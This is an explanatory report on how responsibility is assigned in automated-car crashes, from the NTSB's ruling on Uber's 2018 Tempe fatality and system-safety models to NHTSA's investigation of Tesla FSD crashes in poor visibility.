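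Complacency creates another link, and it can more than cancel out an improvement in the software. Suppose engineers reduce the software's errors from 1 in 10,000 encounters to 1 in 100,000, but the driver's miss rate rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 3. The car now hits someone in 1 of 300,000 encounters, up from 1 in 1,000,000, so the test programme is more than three times as dangerous. Better software lowers the risk only if the driver's miss rate rises by a smaller factor than the software's error rate falls.

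Engineers still have reason to improve the software. If they cut its errors to 1 in 10 million, the car would be safer than at the start even if the driver never looked up. The danger is greatest in between, when the software is good enough that people stop watching but not yet safe without them watching.

A failure that is unlikely in any one encounter becomes likely across a company's fleet. In the example with the original software, if a driver looks away during one encounter, the chance that the software fails just then is 1 in 10,000. A company whose cars meet 100,000 pedestrians should expect about three collisions if its drivers miss a third of the software's errors, and 0.1 if they miss one in a hundred.

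This bears on blame, which Chockler and Halpern define roughly as the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have, given what they know. That expected responsibility is very small for a single glance away, but it can be large for a decision about how to supervise a whole fleet. Halpern adds that what somebody should have known may matter more in law, and Uber was in a better position than any one driver to know how often its drivers looked away.

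### Why people still name one cause

People explaining a house fire mention the dropped cigarette but not the oxygen, though the fire needed both. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that lawyers and ordinary people treat normal circumstances as mere conditions and reserve the word "cause" for something abnormal or for a deliberate human act.

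"Abnormal" can mean unusual or contrary to a rule. In *Cause and Norm* (2009), Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe argue that both kinds of norm affect which alternatives people consider. In an experiment by Knobe and Ben Fraser (2008), administrative assistants are allowed to take a receptionist's pens but professors are not. A professor and an assistant each take one, and the receptionist runs out. Participants were more willing to say that the professor caused the problem than that the assistant did.

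Norms also limit which failures to act count as causes. In Halpern's example, a hospital has 100 doctors, and the one assigned to a patient forgets to treat him. The patient would have recovered if any of the doctors had treated him, but people name the assigned doctor's omission as the cause because only that doctor was expected to treat him.

Vasquez stands out in Tempe for the same reasons. Her job was to watch the road, Uber had banned phones, and Arizona law prohibits drivers from watching video. The software also made a mistake, but engineers expect that of a prototype, and no federal standard specified how well it had to recognise pedestrians. Herzberg broke a rule too, because Arizona law required her to give way to cars when crossing outside a crosswalk, but jaywalking was common enough that safety drivers met it routinely.

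Hitchcock and Knobe defend this kind of selection as useful. People can't consider every way events might have gone differently, so they concentrate on changes worth making. Getting someone to follow a rule is often more practical than changing background conditions, such as removing oxygen from houses to prevent fires.

This defence is reasonable, but it supports naming Vasquez as the cause only if enforcing the phone rule was the best available remedy. A more careful driver would probably have saved Herzberg that night. Keeping Volvo's automatic braking on, or putting a second person in the car, would also have protected pedestrians from the next driver who looked away. If causes are named to find useful changes, the abnormal factor is a good place to start, but changing something normal may prevent more deaths.

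Choosing causes by which norms were broken also favours whoever has the fewest rules to break. Halpern gives the example of a seat belt that fails in a crash. People may call the belt a cause of the death if it fell below the legal standard, but they blame the force of the crash if it met the standard. In March 2018 there were rules for drivers and pedestrians but almost none for automated test cars. If Arizona had required test cars to keep their factory-fitted emergency braking on, and Uber had still switched it off, many people would have named that decision as the cause, though the crash itself would have been the same.

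## How do accident investigations choose among causes?

On 19 November 2019, the three members of the NTSB's board adopted a formal statement of what caused the Tempe crash. It sorts the causes into three groups:

- The probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the driving software, because her personal phone distracted her visually throughout the trip.
- Uber contributed through inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of its safety drivers, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. The board called all of this "a consequence of its inadequate safety culture".
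- Further contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight of testing by Arizona's Department of Transportation.

The driving software appears in this statement only as something the driver failed to watch. But the board's 19 numbered findings include the software's failure to classify Herzberg and predict her path, and the rules that kept it from braking. NHTSA does not appear in the statement at all, although the board criticised it in the findings.

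### Why the software is missing from the ruling

The NTSB does not explain the omission directly, but its analysis suggests a reason. Engineers expect any product under development to fail at times. Unlike most developers, those building automated cars test on public roads, so they have to anticipate failures and protect people from them. The board therefore concluded that the danger posed by a prototype's limitations depends on the safeguards around it. Its finding on misclassification faults Uber for not adequately managing the "anticipated safety risk" of errors like the mislabelling of Herzberg, rather than faulting the software for the error itself. In its causal statement, the board described this failure as Uber's inadequate risk assessment.

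This reasoning works well for judging a test programme. Suppose two companies run the same flawed software. One drives at 25 mph with two people in the car and the factory-installed automatic emergency braking switched on, and the other drives as Uber did in Tempe. Because the software is the same, it can't explain why the second company puts pedestrians in far more danger.

But it also makes it hard to ever count a prototype's software as a cause. Robohub's commentary *almost every thing that went wrong in the uber fatality* accepts that test cars will sometimes fail badly and that the safety driver is the main fallback, but it also says that even the simplest early prototype should be able to detect an obstacle and stop. A developer can reasonably expect some failures on public roads and still have a duty to rule out others on a test track first. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous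 and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) reports that Uber could put new software on public roads without it passing a defined set of track tests.

Appicharla (2025), in *From Nobel Prize(s) to Safety Risk Management*, argues that the board's investigators should have established the failure of Uber's neural network as a contributory cause. They did not examine the machine-learning algorithms, find out whether the training data lacked people like Herzberg, or explain why her label kept changing. The criticism is fair, because without those answers nobody outside Uber can tell how well its later changes addressed the problem.

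The board had no benchmark for perception. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Sumwalt (2019) acknowledged that a "vision test" for automated cars would be difficult to develop. Investigators therefore could not say that Uber's software fell below standard, but they could still have asked why it failed.

### Naming the person with the least control

The NTSB treated expected failures by the driver differently from expected failures by the software. It found that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation, yet it named the driver as the probable cause. If an expected software failure shifts attention to the safeguards, an expected failure by the driver should too.

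Green finds this astonishing, since he agrees with almost all of the board's analysis. He notes that the board never defines "probable cause" in its report, and he suspects that it followed a tradition in air safety. Jerome Lederer, an early American air-safety official, treated the proximate cause as the probable one and more remote causes as contributing factors. On that reading, the ruling means little more than that the driver had the last chance to prevent the crash.

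Green points out that the ruling is inconsistent even by that rule, because Herzberg's crossing and the software's failure were just as close to the impact as the driver's glance at her phone. He also cites a review by Holden (2009) of 27 NTSB investigations, in which the board named a human as the cause of 26 accidents. Many of those people may well have made serious mistakes, so the count doesn't prove bias, but it suggests that the board looks for the cause among the people at the controls.

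Green would instead ask who had the most time, knowledge and resources to prevent the crash, and he answers Uber and Herzberg. The case for Uber is strong, but he overstates the case for Herzberg, because she could not have known that the approaching car was a prototype that made no allowance for jaywalkers. The NTSB could not determine whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed, or assumed it would brake for her.

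A safety driver can choose whether to use a phone, which might justify treating her differently from the software, but choice matters mainly for assigning fault, which the board says it does not do. MIT Technology Review observed that safety drivers often have little influence over the design of the technology they work with. If a ruling names a safety driver first, readers will probably take it as blame, whatever the board intended.

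Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, filed his concurring statement six days after the ruling. He rejected the word "accident" because only the exact time and place had been unpredictable. He noted that Vasquez knew the phone rule, and explained her behavior by citing her 73 successful trips and "Automation complacency!" He applied the same phrase to Uber's managers, who had removed the second person from the car because everything was going so well. Green quotes the passage about Vasquez as the NTSB's own, but it expresses only Landsberg's view.

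Landsberg still agreed with the ruling. He also held that Herzberg had some responsibility for her own safety, and he urged NHTSA to put safety ahead of technology. His remark about Uber is useful because it attributes complacency to the company's office staff as well as the driver, and the staff had more time to notice it.

### Safety culture and the recommendations

By "safety culture" the NTSB means the shared values, attitudes and skills that shape how an organisation manages safety. It judged Uber's against the four parts of a safety management system, a method that aviation developed:

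| Part | Purpose | What the NTSB found at Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Sets out methods and who is responsible | No company-wide safety plan |
| Risk management | Identifies risks and adds controls | Too few backups for software errors |
| Safety assurance | Checks that the controls work | Cameras in the cars, but little review of the video |
| Safety promotion | Trains staff and informs them | Drivers did not individually sign the phone policy |

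Uber's head of operations also served as its safety manager and had no experience in safety management. The company's policy was to test drivers for drugs before hiring them, at random, and after crashes, but Vasquez never took a test, even after this crash. The NTSB found no sign that she was impaired, but it used the missing tests as evidence that Uber did not enforce its own rules.

"Inadequate safety culture" can easily become a circular explanation if the missing safeguards it is meant to explain are also the only evidence for it. The details above avoid this because each describes a task that somebody could have done. The recommendations also name specific tasks.

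The board asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments and to evaluate them, including whether each company adequately monitors its safety drivers. It asked Arizona to require an application from every developer, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive drivers, and to have experts review it before granting a permit. It asked the motor vehicle administrators' association to encourage other states to do the same. It also asked Uber to finish its safety management system, which the company expected to take until 2024.

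NHTSA (2020) declined to require the assessments. It replied that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information, and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to advance safety and transparency. Arizona had suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash but had not changed its rules by the time of the ruling, so any other company could still test as Uber had.

A state could do more, as Pennsylvania did. Its July 2018 guidance asked for either a second person or enhanced driver training in any test above 25 mph. Officials said the Tempe crash had strongly influenced the guidance. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six developers testing there had obtained one.

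### Layers of defence

In *Human Error* (1990) and later work, the British psychologist James Reason developed the best-known model of how failures at different levels of an organisation combine. An organisation puts several layers of defence between a hazard and the people it could harm. Each layer has weaknesses, which Reason compared to the holes in slices of Swiss cheese. The holes open, close and move, and harm occurs when they briefly line up.

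James Reason distinguished active failures from latent conditions. An active failure is a mistake or rule violation by someone in direct contact with the hazard, and its effect is almost immediate. A latent condition comes from an earlier decision by a designer, manager or regulator, and it may do no harm for years.

| Layer | Weakness in Tempe | When it arose |
|---|---|---|
| Path prediction | No allowance for jaywalkers | During software design |
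| Uber's emergency braking | One-second delay, then only gentle braking | During software design |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off during automated driving | When Uber converted the car |
| State approval | No application needed | 2015, when Arizona set its rules |
| Second person in the car | No longer there | Five months before the crash |
| Review of driver video | Rare | Throughout the test programme |
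| Safety driver | Looking down | Seconds before impact |

In Reason's terms, only the last row describes an active failure by a person. The other weaknesses were latent conditions, already present when the car left the garage. The NTSB named the active failure as the probable cause and listed some of the latent conditions as contributing factors.

The model of safeguards as separate slices fits the Tempe crash less well in one respect, because the safeguards relied on each other. Uber limited its software's braking because a driver was there to take over, and the driver relaxed because she rarely had to. A company that counts its safeguards without checking how they depend on each other will overestimate its protection.

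### Tempe as a failure of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) that deals with this kind of dependence. She described it in a 2004 paper and in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). STAMP treats safety as a problem of control rather than of preventing individual failures.

A thermostat is a simple controller. It switches the heating on and off to reach a target temperature, using feedback from a thermometer. If the thermometer hangs in a draught, the thermostat will overheat the room even though every part works. Leveson applies the same idea to people and organisations. Each controller enforces some safety constraint on whatever it controls, and acts on a process model of the current situation, which for a person is a set of beliefs.

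A controller can contribute to an accident in four ways. It may fail to act when needed, act when it should not, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late. In Tempe, Uber's software acted too late, and the safety driver did not act until the last moment.

CAST, or Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory, is Leveson's procedure for applying the model to an accident:

1. Define the system, the hazard, and the constraints that should have prevented harm.
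2. Map who or what controls whom, from the regulator down to the brakes.
3. For each controller, find out what it did, what feedback it had, and why its action seemed right at the time.
4. Look for problems across the whole structure, such as poor communication or gradual changes.
5. Recommend changes to the structure.

The first step is to decide how far the system extends. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines a sociotechnical AI system as one made up of technical parts, human agents and institutions. The boundary has to be that wide for the Tempe crash because the main constraint was that a test car must not hit a pedestrian even when its software makes a mistake, and no single part could guarantee that.

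Applied to the facts in the NTSB's report, the third step gives roughly this:

| Controller | Constraint to enforce | Missing or poor feedback | Flawed model or belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Stay clear of anything crossing the car's path | Earlier positions, lost with each new label | The object is stationary or will follow its lane |
| Safety driver | Watch the road and correct the software | No alert until 0.2 seconds before impact | The car will handle whatever comes up |
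| Supervisors | Make sure drivers watch the road | Video that they rarely reviewed | No complaint means no problem |
| Uber's managers and engineers | Keep the risk to the public acceptable | No routine measure of drivers' attention | An attentive driver will cover emergencies |
| Arizona | Allow only safe test programmes | No applications to review | A person in the seat is safeguard enough |
| NHTSA | Keep unsafe vehicle technology off the road | Voluntary reports that it did not evaluate | Voluntary disclosure will do for now |

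Investigators can read the software's predictions in a log, but they have no such record of what a manager believed. They infer the beliefs of people and agencies partly from their actions.

The table suggests that the software and the driver each lacked information about the other. Uber's software withheld braking for a second so that the driver could take over, but it couldn't tell whether she was looking at the road, because the camera facing her only made a recording. She had no signal that the software kept changing its classification of an object ahead. If Uber had linked the camera to the driving software, the car could have slowed down whenever the driver looked away for more than a few seconds. This change wouldn't have required better perception or a more disciplined driver, so people who argue over which of the two failed can easily miss it.

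Investigators using Leveson's method also look for controllers that may give conflicting commands, as Uber's and Volvo's braking systems could have done, and for misleading feedback. For example, California requires developers to report each year how often their software disengages, but Koopman and Osyk (2019), whom the NTSB cites, warn that a company could improve its figures by letting the software stay in control closer to its limits.

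CAST doesn't measure how much each flaw contributed to a crash. An analyst who wants to know whether linking the camera would have saved Herzberg still has to work through the timings, as with any other but-for question.

### Two academic reanalyses

Two academic studies used largely the same evidence as the NTSB but did not name a main cause. Macrae, who studies organisational risk, coded 48 official, corporate and press documents for factors that led to the crash. He grouped these into five sources of risk: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what an organisation knows and how it learns) and cultural.

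His account covers pressures inside Uber that the causal statement leaves out. Safety drivers could not halt testing when they saw a problem, and some reportedly felt pressure to drive as many miles as possible. Uber had disbanded a team of specialist drivers who tested cars in difficult situations. It had chosen Arizona partly for the state's light regulation, after California revoked its permission to test. According to Ryan and colleagues' summary of the analysis, Uber also learned slowly from its road data because there was too much to review.

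Some of this comes from press interviews with current and former staff, which are weaker evidence than logs and video. But it helps explain why Uber assessed its risks so poorly, whereas the NTSB mostly records that Uber assessed them poorly.

Ryan and colleagues address a different problem, which is that "responsible" has several meanings. They distinguish four:

- Role responsibility is having a task or duty.
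- Causal responsibility is having contributed to the outcome.
- Legal responsibility is liability to punishment or to pay compensation.
- Moral responsibility is deserving praise or blame.

They first drew a diagram of who had which task before the crash. They then marked how each task went wrong, using prompts such as "missing", "late", "insufficient" and "overloaded", and changed the links between actors and tasks to show the resulting kind of responsibility. In their model, the driving software was causally responsible for a late warning but could not be morally responsible, because it is not a moral agent. The driver was morally accountable for insufficient monitoring, and Uber was morally responsible for its safety culture.

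Their table of findings lists every factor except the emergency services' response as a causal contribution, yet only the driver has a criminal conviction. They call a person in this position a "liability sink", a concept closely related to the "moral crumple zone". This supports Green's complaint about the ruling, though it concerns the outcome in court rather than the board's reasoning.

Their judgement that Uber's poor risk analysis was only a causal contribution is doubtful. They reason that staff were under so much pressure that the poor analysis was possibly not voluntary. That may excuse a junior engineer who was afraid to speak up, but it is a poor excuse for the company, whose managers could have relieved the pressure by testing more slowly.

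Both studies describe the software's role more clearly than the NTSB's causal statement does. Macrae lists technology as one of five sources of risk, and Ryan and colleagues record the software's contribution without having to decide whether it mattered more than the driver's. But neither study identifies which problem a regulator should fix first. The NTSB's numbered recommendations are more useful for that, even though its choice of probable cause is harder to defend.

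### What safety standards require before a company relies on a driver

Investigators assess after a crash whether it was reasonable to rely on a safety driver. Engineering standards address a similar question in advance. Three standards matter most for automated cars, and each covers a different kind of problem.

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4), and controllability (C0 to C3). Controllability is how likely the driver or others are to avoid the harm. C1 means that at least 99% of drivers could usually avoid it, C2 at least 90%, and C3 fewer than 90%. Together, the three ratings determine how rigorously the company must develop the system, from level A to D, the strictest.

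Suppose a fault stops a car from braking for a pedestrian. The harm could be fatal (S3) and the situation is common (E4). If the company rates the hazard C3, level D applies. If it rates the hazard C1, because a driver will almost always step in, the requirement falls to level B. Relying on a human therefore lets a company build the technology less rigorously, so the rating needs good evidence. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of drivers could cope, a company would have to test about 299 drivers without a failure.

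In the track experiment by Victor and colleagues, 72% of the supervisors avoided the obstacle, which would put the hazard in C3. These supervisors were not professional safety drivers, but on that evidence Uber could not have claimed that its own safety drivers reduced the risk by much.

ISO 26262 would not have covered the main problem in Tempe, because the standard addresses malfunctions in production cars. Uber's car was a test vehicle, and its software was not malfunctioning when it mislabelled Herzberg.

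ISO 21448 fills that gap by covering hazards that arise when a system works as designed but doesn't perform well enough, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as a person pushing a bicycle across the middle of a block, and then improve the system, restrict where it operates, or hand control to the driver. Before choosing the last option, they have to consider whether drivers will rely on the system too much, and what to do about it. Uber knew about jaywalkers and phone use, so the standard would have required it to deal with both. But a preliminary version appeared only in 2019, and the full standard in 2022.

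UL 4600, published in 2020, is for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a defined use. The developer can't fill a gap in that argument by assuming a driver will take over. If safety depends on some other human task, such as cleaning the sensors, the developer has to give reasons to believe people will do it. Appicharla cites Koopman, one of the standard's main authors, as saying that UL 4600 serves as an umbrella over the two ISO standards.

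None of the three was written mainly for a prototype with a safety driver, but from 2015 SAE International's guideline J3018 covered such tests, including the training and oversight of drivers. Stanton and colleagues (2019), whom Appicharla also cites, say that a lack of standards left Uber without technical guidance. That is true of designing the automation but less true of supervising it.

Koopman and Osyk proposed a safety case for this kind of testing. A company would have to show that the supervisor stays alert and can respond in time, that they can handle the failures that occur, and that the software fails in ways that suit human supervision. Uber had trained its drivers to handle failures, but it had little evidence that they stayed alert. Its software also failed rarely and without warning, which makes a supervisor's job particularly hard.

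### Does spreading the causes let everyone off?

If an investigation finds a dozen contributors, each can blame the others. Ryan and colleagues discuss this as the "problem of many hands", a term from the political theorist Dennis Thompson. When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be hard even in principle to say who is responsible. The difficulty affects their own model, which represents Uber as a single institution because the public documents do not name the individuals who made the decisions.

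Explaining each person's conduct by their circumstances can also go on without end. An investigator can trace the driver's lapse to Uber's staffing, the staffing to commercial pressure, and that pressure to competitors and investors. Green concedes that where the investigator stops depends on their goal. If circumstances excuse the driver, they might seem to excuse her managers too.

But in Tempe, responsibility was unclear long before anyone analysed the crash. Safety was an extra duty for the head of operations. Sixteen supervisors had access to the video, but none was assigned to watch it regularly. Arizona and NHTSA each left part of the oversight to the other. System-level analysis exposed these gaps, which would all have stayed open if investigators had named only the driver. It can help close them if investigators assign each missing constraint to someone with the authority to enforce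 it.

The objection is fair when a list of contributors stops at phrases like "organisational factors". An analysis avoids it if it specifies precisely who should do what. The NTSB's call for Arizona to review applications before granting permits is precise enough, because anyone can check whether the state has done it.

The board can recommend changes but can't order them, so the tasks it assigns may not be carried out. NHTSA refused, for example. Uber accepted the board's recommendation, but in January 2021 it sold its self-driving division to Aurora, a rival developer, about three years before the safety management system was due to be complete.

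## What do crashes with driver assistance in poor visibility show?

An ordinary car owner using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) has much the same job as Uber's safety driver. Tesla classes the system as Level 2 driver assistance and has added "(Supervised)" to its name.

Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating crashes in which FSD's cameras had a poor view of the road. The agency suspects that the software also failed to warn drivers of the problem, so the investigation concerns both perception and supervision.

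### The federal investigation

NHTSA opened the investigation after four crashes were reported under a federal order. According to the opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), each car had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. NHTSA estimated that 2,410,002 vehicles had the system available.

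On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. According to a Reuters report in Malay Mail, NHTSA must take this step before it can seek a recall. An engineering analysis can also end without the agency finding a defect, as Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* points out.

NHTSA's new opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles: the 2016–2026 Model S and X, 2017–2026 Model 3, 2020–2026 Model Y and 2023–2026 Cybertruck. It reports nine crashes, including the one that killed the pedestrian, and lists six recent incidents that may be related.

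The investigation concerns conditions that the car cannot clear, and darkness is not among them. NHTSA explains in a footnote to a later letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), that a car may be able to overcome darkness with its headlights, as it can clear rain with its wipers.

The alleged defect has also changed. In 2024, NHTSA was asking whether FSD reacted appropriately to poor visibility, but by 2026 it was asking whether FSD detected that its view had deteriorated and warned the driver.

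### Losing sight of the road without warning the driver

Tesla's cars used to combine cameras with radar. In mid-2021, the company began moving to cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision, and added a degradation detection system. This software is supposed to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and alert the driver.

NHTSA alleges that glare or dust impaired the cameras, and that the degradation detection system either failed to detect this or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

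An alert immediately before a crash is almost useless. At 60 mph, a car needs about 40 metres to stop if it brakes as hard as Tempe police calculated the Uber car could. A driver who takes 2.4 seconds to respond, like the supervisors in Merat and Jamson's simulator, travels another 64 metres before braking. To stop in time, this driver needs the alert nearly four seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. With only two seconds' warning, the car hits the obstacle at full speed because the driver has not yet begun to brake.

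Detecting poor visibility is itself a perception task, with the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as detecting a pedestrian. If the system warns drivers about harmless haze, they may learn to ignore its warnings. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its counts of both kinds of error, and for details of any updates meant to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility.

Warnings connect the two explanations because the driving software produces them and the human supervisor depends on them. Uber's software had no such warning, since it did not treat repeated changes in how it labeled an object as a fault. Tesla built a check on its software's perception, but if NHTSA is right, the check failed in the conditions it was designed for.

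An attentive driver can usually see fog or glare without an alert, but can't see how well the software is coping with it. A car that keeps its speed without any warning gives the impression that it is coping. NHTSA wrote in its July 2026 letter that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. A better alert would help drivers recognize that the system is impaired, but might do little to make them understand that they are responsible. Research on complacency also suggests that drivers check less as they come to trust the system.

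Poor visibility also makes it harder for the driver to see, so the software and the driver are more likely to fail at the same time. The driver can reduce this risk by slowing down, but has less reason to if they don't know the software is working poorly.

### The death of Johna Story

The fatal crash in the investigation happened on 28 November 2023, on an Arizona highway between Flagstaff and Phoenix. Johna Story, 71, had left her vehicle to help direct traffic around cars that had crashed in blinding sun glare, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Jalopnik's *Tesla Quietly Settles Suit Over Pedestrian Killed By FSD*. A Tesla Model Y using FSD then hit her at high speed. Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal ‘Full Self-Driving’ pedestrian crash* calls this the first known pedestrian death tied to the system.

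The earlier crash suggests that the glare was bad enough to blind people as well as cameras, so a driver without FSD might also have hit Story. But a driver who can't see the road has an obvious reason to slow down, and a system that can't detect it should also slow down or alert the driver.

Story's daughter sued Tesla, and they had settled by late June 2026 without disclosing the terms. The Next Web's *Tesla settles a fatal Full Self-Driving crash lawsuit* reports that her lawyer said she was happy to put it behind her, and that Tesla's lawyer did not respond. Unlike the case over a crash in Key Largo, Florida, this one never reached a jury, so no court decided whether the software, the driver or both were at fault. The settlement does not end the federal investigation.

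### Tesla's update and its position

Tesla reported the Arizona death to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the update, although NHTSA does not say so.

Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. This is a modest claim, even though Tesla had the most to gain from a higher number. "Affected" could mean that the driver would have got an earlier alert but still crashed. When NHTSA upgraded the case in March 2026, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

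Tesla has made a stronger claim about another change. On an earnings call in April 2025, it said that "direct photon-counting" eliminated the loss of camera performance in glare, as NHTSA noted when it closed the preliminary stage of the case. The software presumably works from the sensor's raw light readings, which contain detail that ordinary image processing discards. That could help when the image is bright but usable. It could not recover detail from a saturated part of the sensor, and it would help less with fog or dust. NHTSA has asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether the change would have made a difference.

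Tesla says it has changed the cameras on older vehicles and is working with regulators, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. Its general position, as Reuters summarised it in March 2026, is that FSD handles the most stressful parts of driving but the driver must pay attention and intervene if needed. Tesla did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment on the upgraded investigation.

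### Radar, alerts and what Tesla tells drivers

One of the 24 requests in NHTSA's letter of 2 July 2026 concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers the document particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras, and asks for the related emails, meeting notes and test records.

The title suggests that radar would have prevented these crashes, but it doesn't establish this. Radar might have detected the vehicles that FSD lost track of, but it has more trouble detecting a person such as Story.

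In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has also asked why Tesla made the change and requested any tests of how it affected drivers' responses. Tesla may have had a sensible reason, such as too many false alarms. But a driver looking away from the screen can still hear a chime without seeing the message, so the change removed the part of the warning most likely to reach an inattentive driver.

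The agency also wants to know what drivers believe the system can do. It listed 15 public claims by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked whether each was accurate and whether it implied more automation than the cars have. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD could drive in "whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight that it could operate in all conditions. When a driver asked whether he could text while using it, Musk answered that he could, depending on surrounding traffic.

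These statements conflict with Tesla's manuals, which tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive. In a 2025 message, NHTSA had already objected to a feature that seemed to recommend FSD to drowsy drivers, who are least able to supervise it. Uber enforced its phone ban poorly, but its staff at least knew what the company expected, whereas a Tesla owner who reads both the manual and Musk's posts gets conflicting accounts of what a driver must do.

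NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended Tesla's deadline from 12 August to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on the radar document, the individual crashes and the driver alerts. Answers to the questions about mileage and the change of colour were still due on 12 August.

### The Vallejo crash

A more recent death did happen in the dark. At about 2:35 a.m. on 22 October 2026, a Tesla hit and killed a man crossing Interstate 80 on foot in Vallejo, California. The headline of the Los Angeles Times article, *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026), presents the car's use of FSD as fact, but the article attributes this to the driver, who told the California Highway Patrol that the system was on.

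Much of the remaining detail comes from the car's dashcam video, which the driver gave to the police. The Tesla was travelling at about 70 mph in the second lane from the left, according to CBS News' *Pedestrian killed in overnight crash on I-80 in Vallejo*. The man walked onto the freeway from the right shoulder and into the Tesla's path. The car braked and steered left, but its right front corner hit him. At least one other vehicle appears to have hit him as he lay on the road, and did not stop.

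The braking shows that either the driver or the software detected the man before the impact, but the police have not said which. They also haven't said how early the braking began, whether FSD had given an alert, or how well the interchange was lit. The police mention no fog, dust or glare in their published account, so nothing so far suggests that the crash involved the defect NHTSA alleges.

The speed alone would have made the crash hard to avoid. A driver at 70 mph who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs about 100 metres to stop on a dry road. If low-beam headlights reveal a pedestrian at 50 metres, the car reaches him in 1.6 seconds, just as the driver starts to brake. Software can react faster, but even with no delay the car would need about 54 metres to stop. The missing detail matters because street lighting could have made him visible much earlier.

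Barmann (2026), in *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo*, reports that officers did not cite the driver at the scene, but prosecutors could still charge him if the investigation finds him responsible. Investigators need the car's logs to establish what happened, because the logs should record whether FSD was engaged and whether the driver or the car applied the brakes.

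### Why a driver's account is not enough

Four months earlier, a crash in Katy, Texas, had shown how much those logs can change the account of a crash. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street at high speed and hit a brick house, killing Martha Avila, 76, in her front room. The driver told police that the car's automated driving assistance was on. The Next Web reported that a Tesla "on Autopilot" had hit the house.

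Within days, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the software, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Tesla had an interest in saying so, but the NTSB's preliminary findings of 15 July, based on data from the car, supported his account. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged FSD and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit, in clear weather and daylight.

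The driver's statement was therefore incomplete rather than simply false, because FSD was engaged but he was controlling the speed. Covering Katy, a local news site, reports that prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and the record of the pedal's position does not show why he pressed it.

The opposite mistake also occurs. A Model 3 crashed at 104 mph in Clute, Texas, in May 2026, killing its driver, and neither police statements nor news reports mentioned driver assistance. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* reported that Tesla's filing to NHTSA listed it as "verified engaged". As with the Katy crash, that phrase alone can't establish that the software was responsible. The driver may have been pressing the accelerator in Clute too, but the public record doesn't show whether that happened.

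### What the crash data leave out

Electrek explains that federal rules require carmakers to report certain crashes in which driver assistance was engaged within 30 seconds of impact. These include crashes where the software handed over control just before the collision, but also crashes like the one in Katy, so not every reported crash was a software failure.

The reports need a lot of sorting. In an earlier investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's other driver-assistance system, NHTSA excluded almost four in ten of 956 crashes. It set aside 165 because another vehicle was at fault, 81 because they were unrelated to Autopilot or it was not fully engaged, and 131 because they were indeterminate.

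Outsiders can't easily repeat this work because Tesla withholds much of the information as confidential. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two reports on cars that had stopped in live freeway lanes and were hit by other vehicles. In both reports, Tesla redacted the account of the crash, the software version and the field for where the system is meant to operate. Without the software version, outsiders can't tell whether a car had the update that was supposed to fix a problem. When Land Line looked at NHTSA's page for the visibility investigation, nearly all of the 55 documents were either fully redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction.

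Journalists have recovered some of the missing details by matching the redacted reports to local news. Electrek compares the time, city, vehicle and outcome, and checks that no other crash that month fits. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more cases in November. This method can identify a crash, but it can't recover what the cameras detected or when the driver got an alert.

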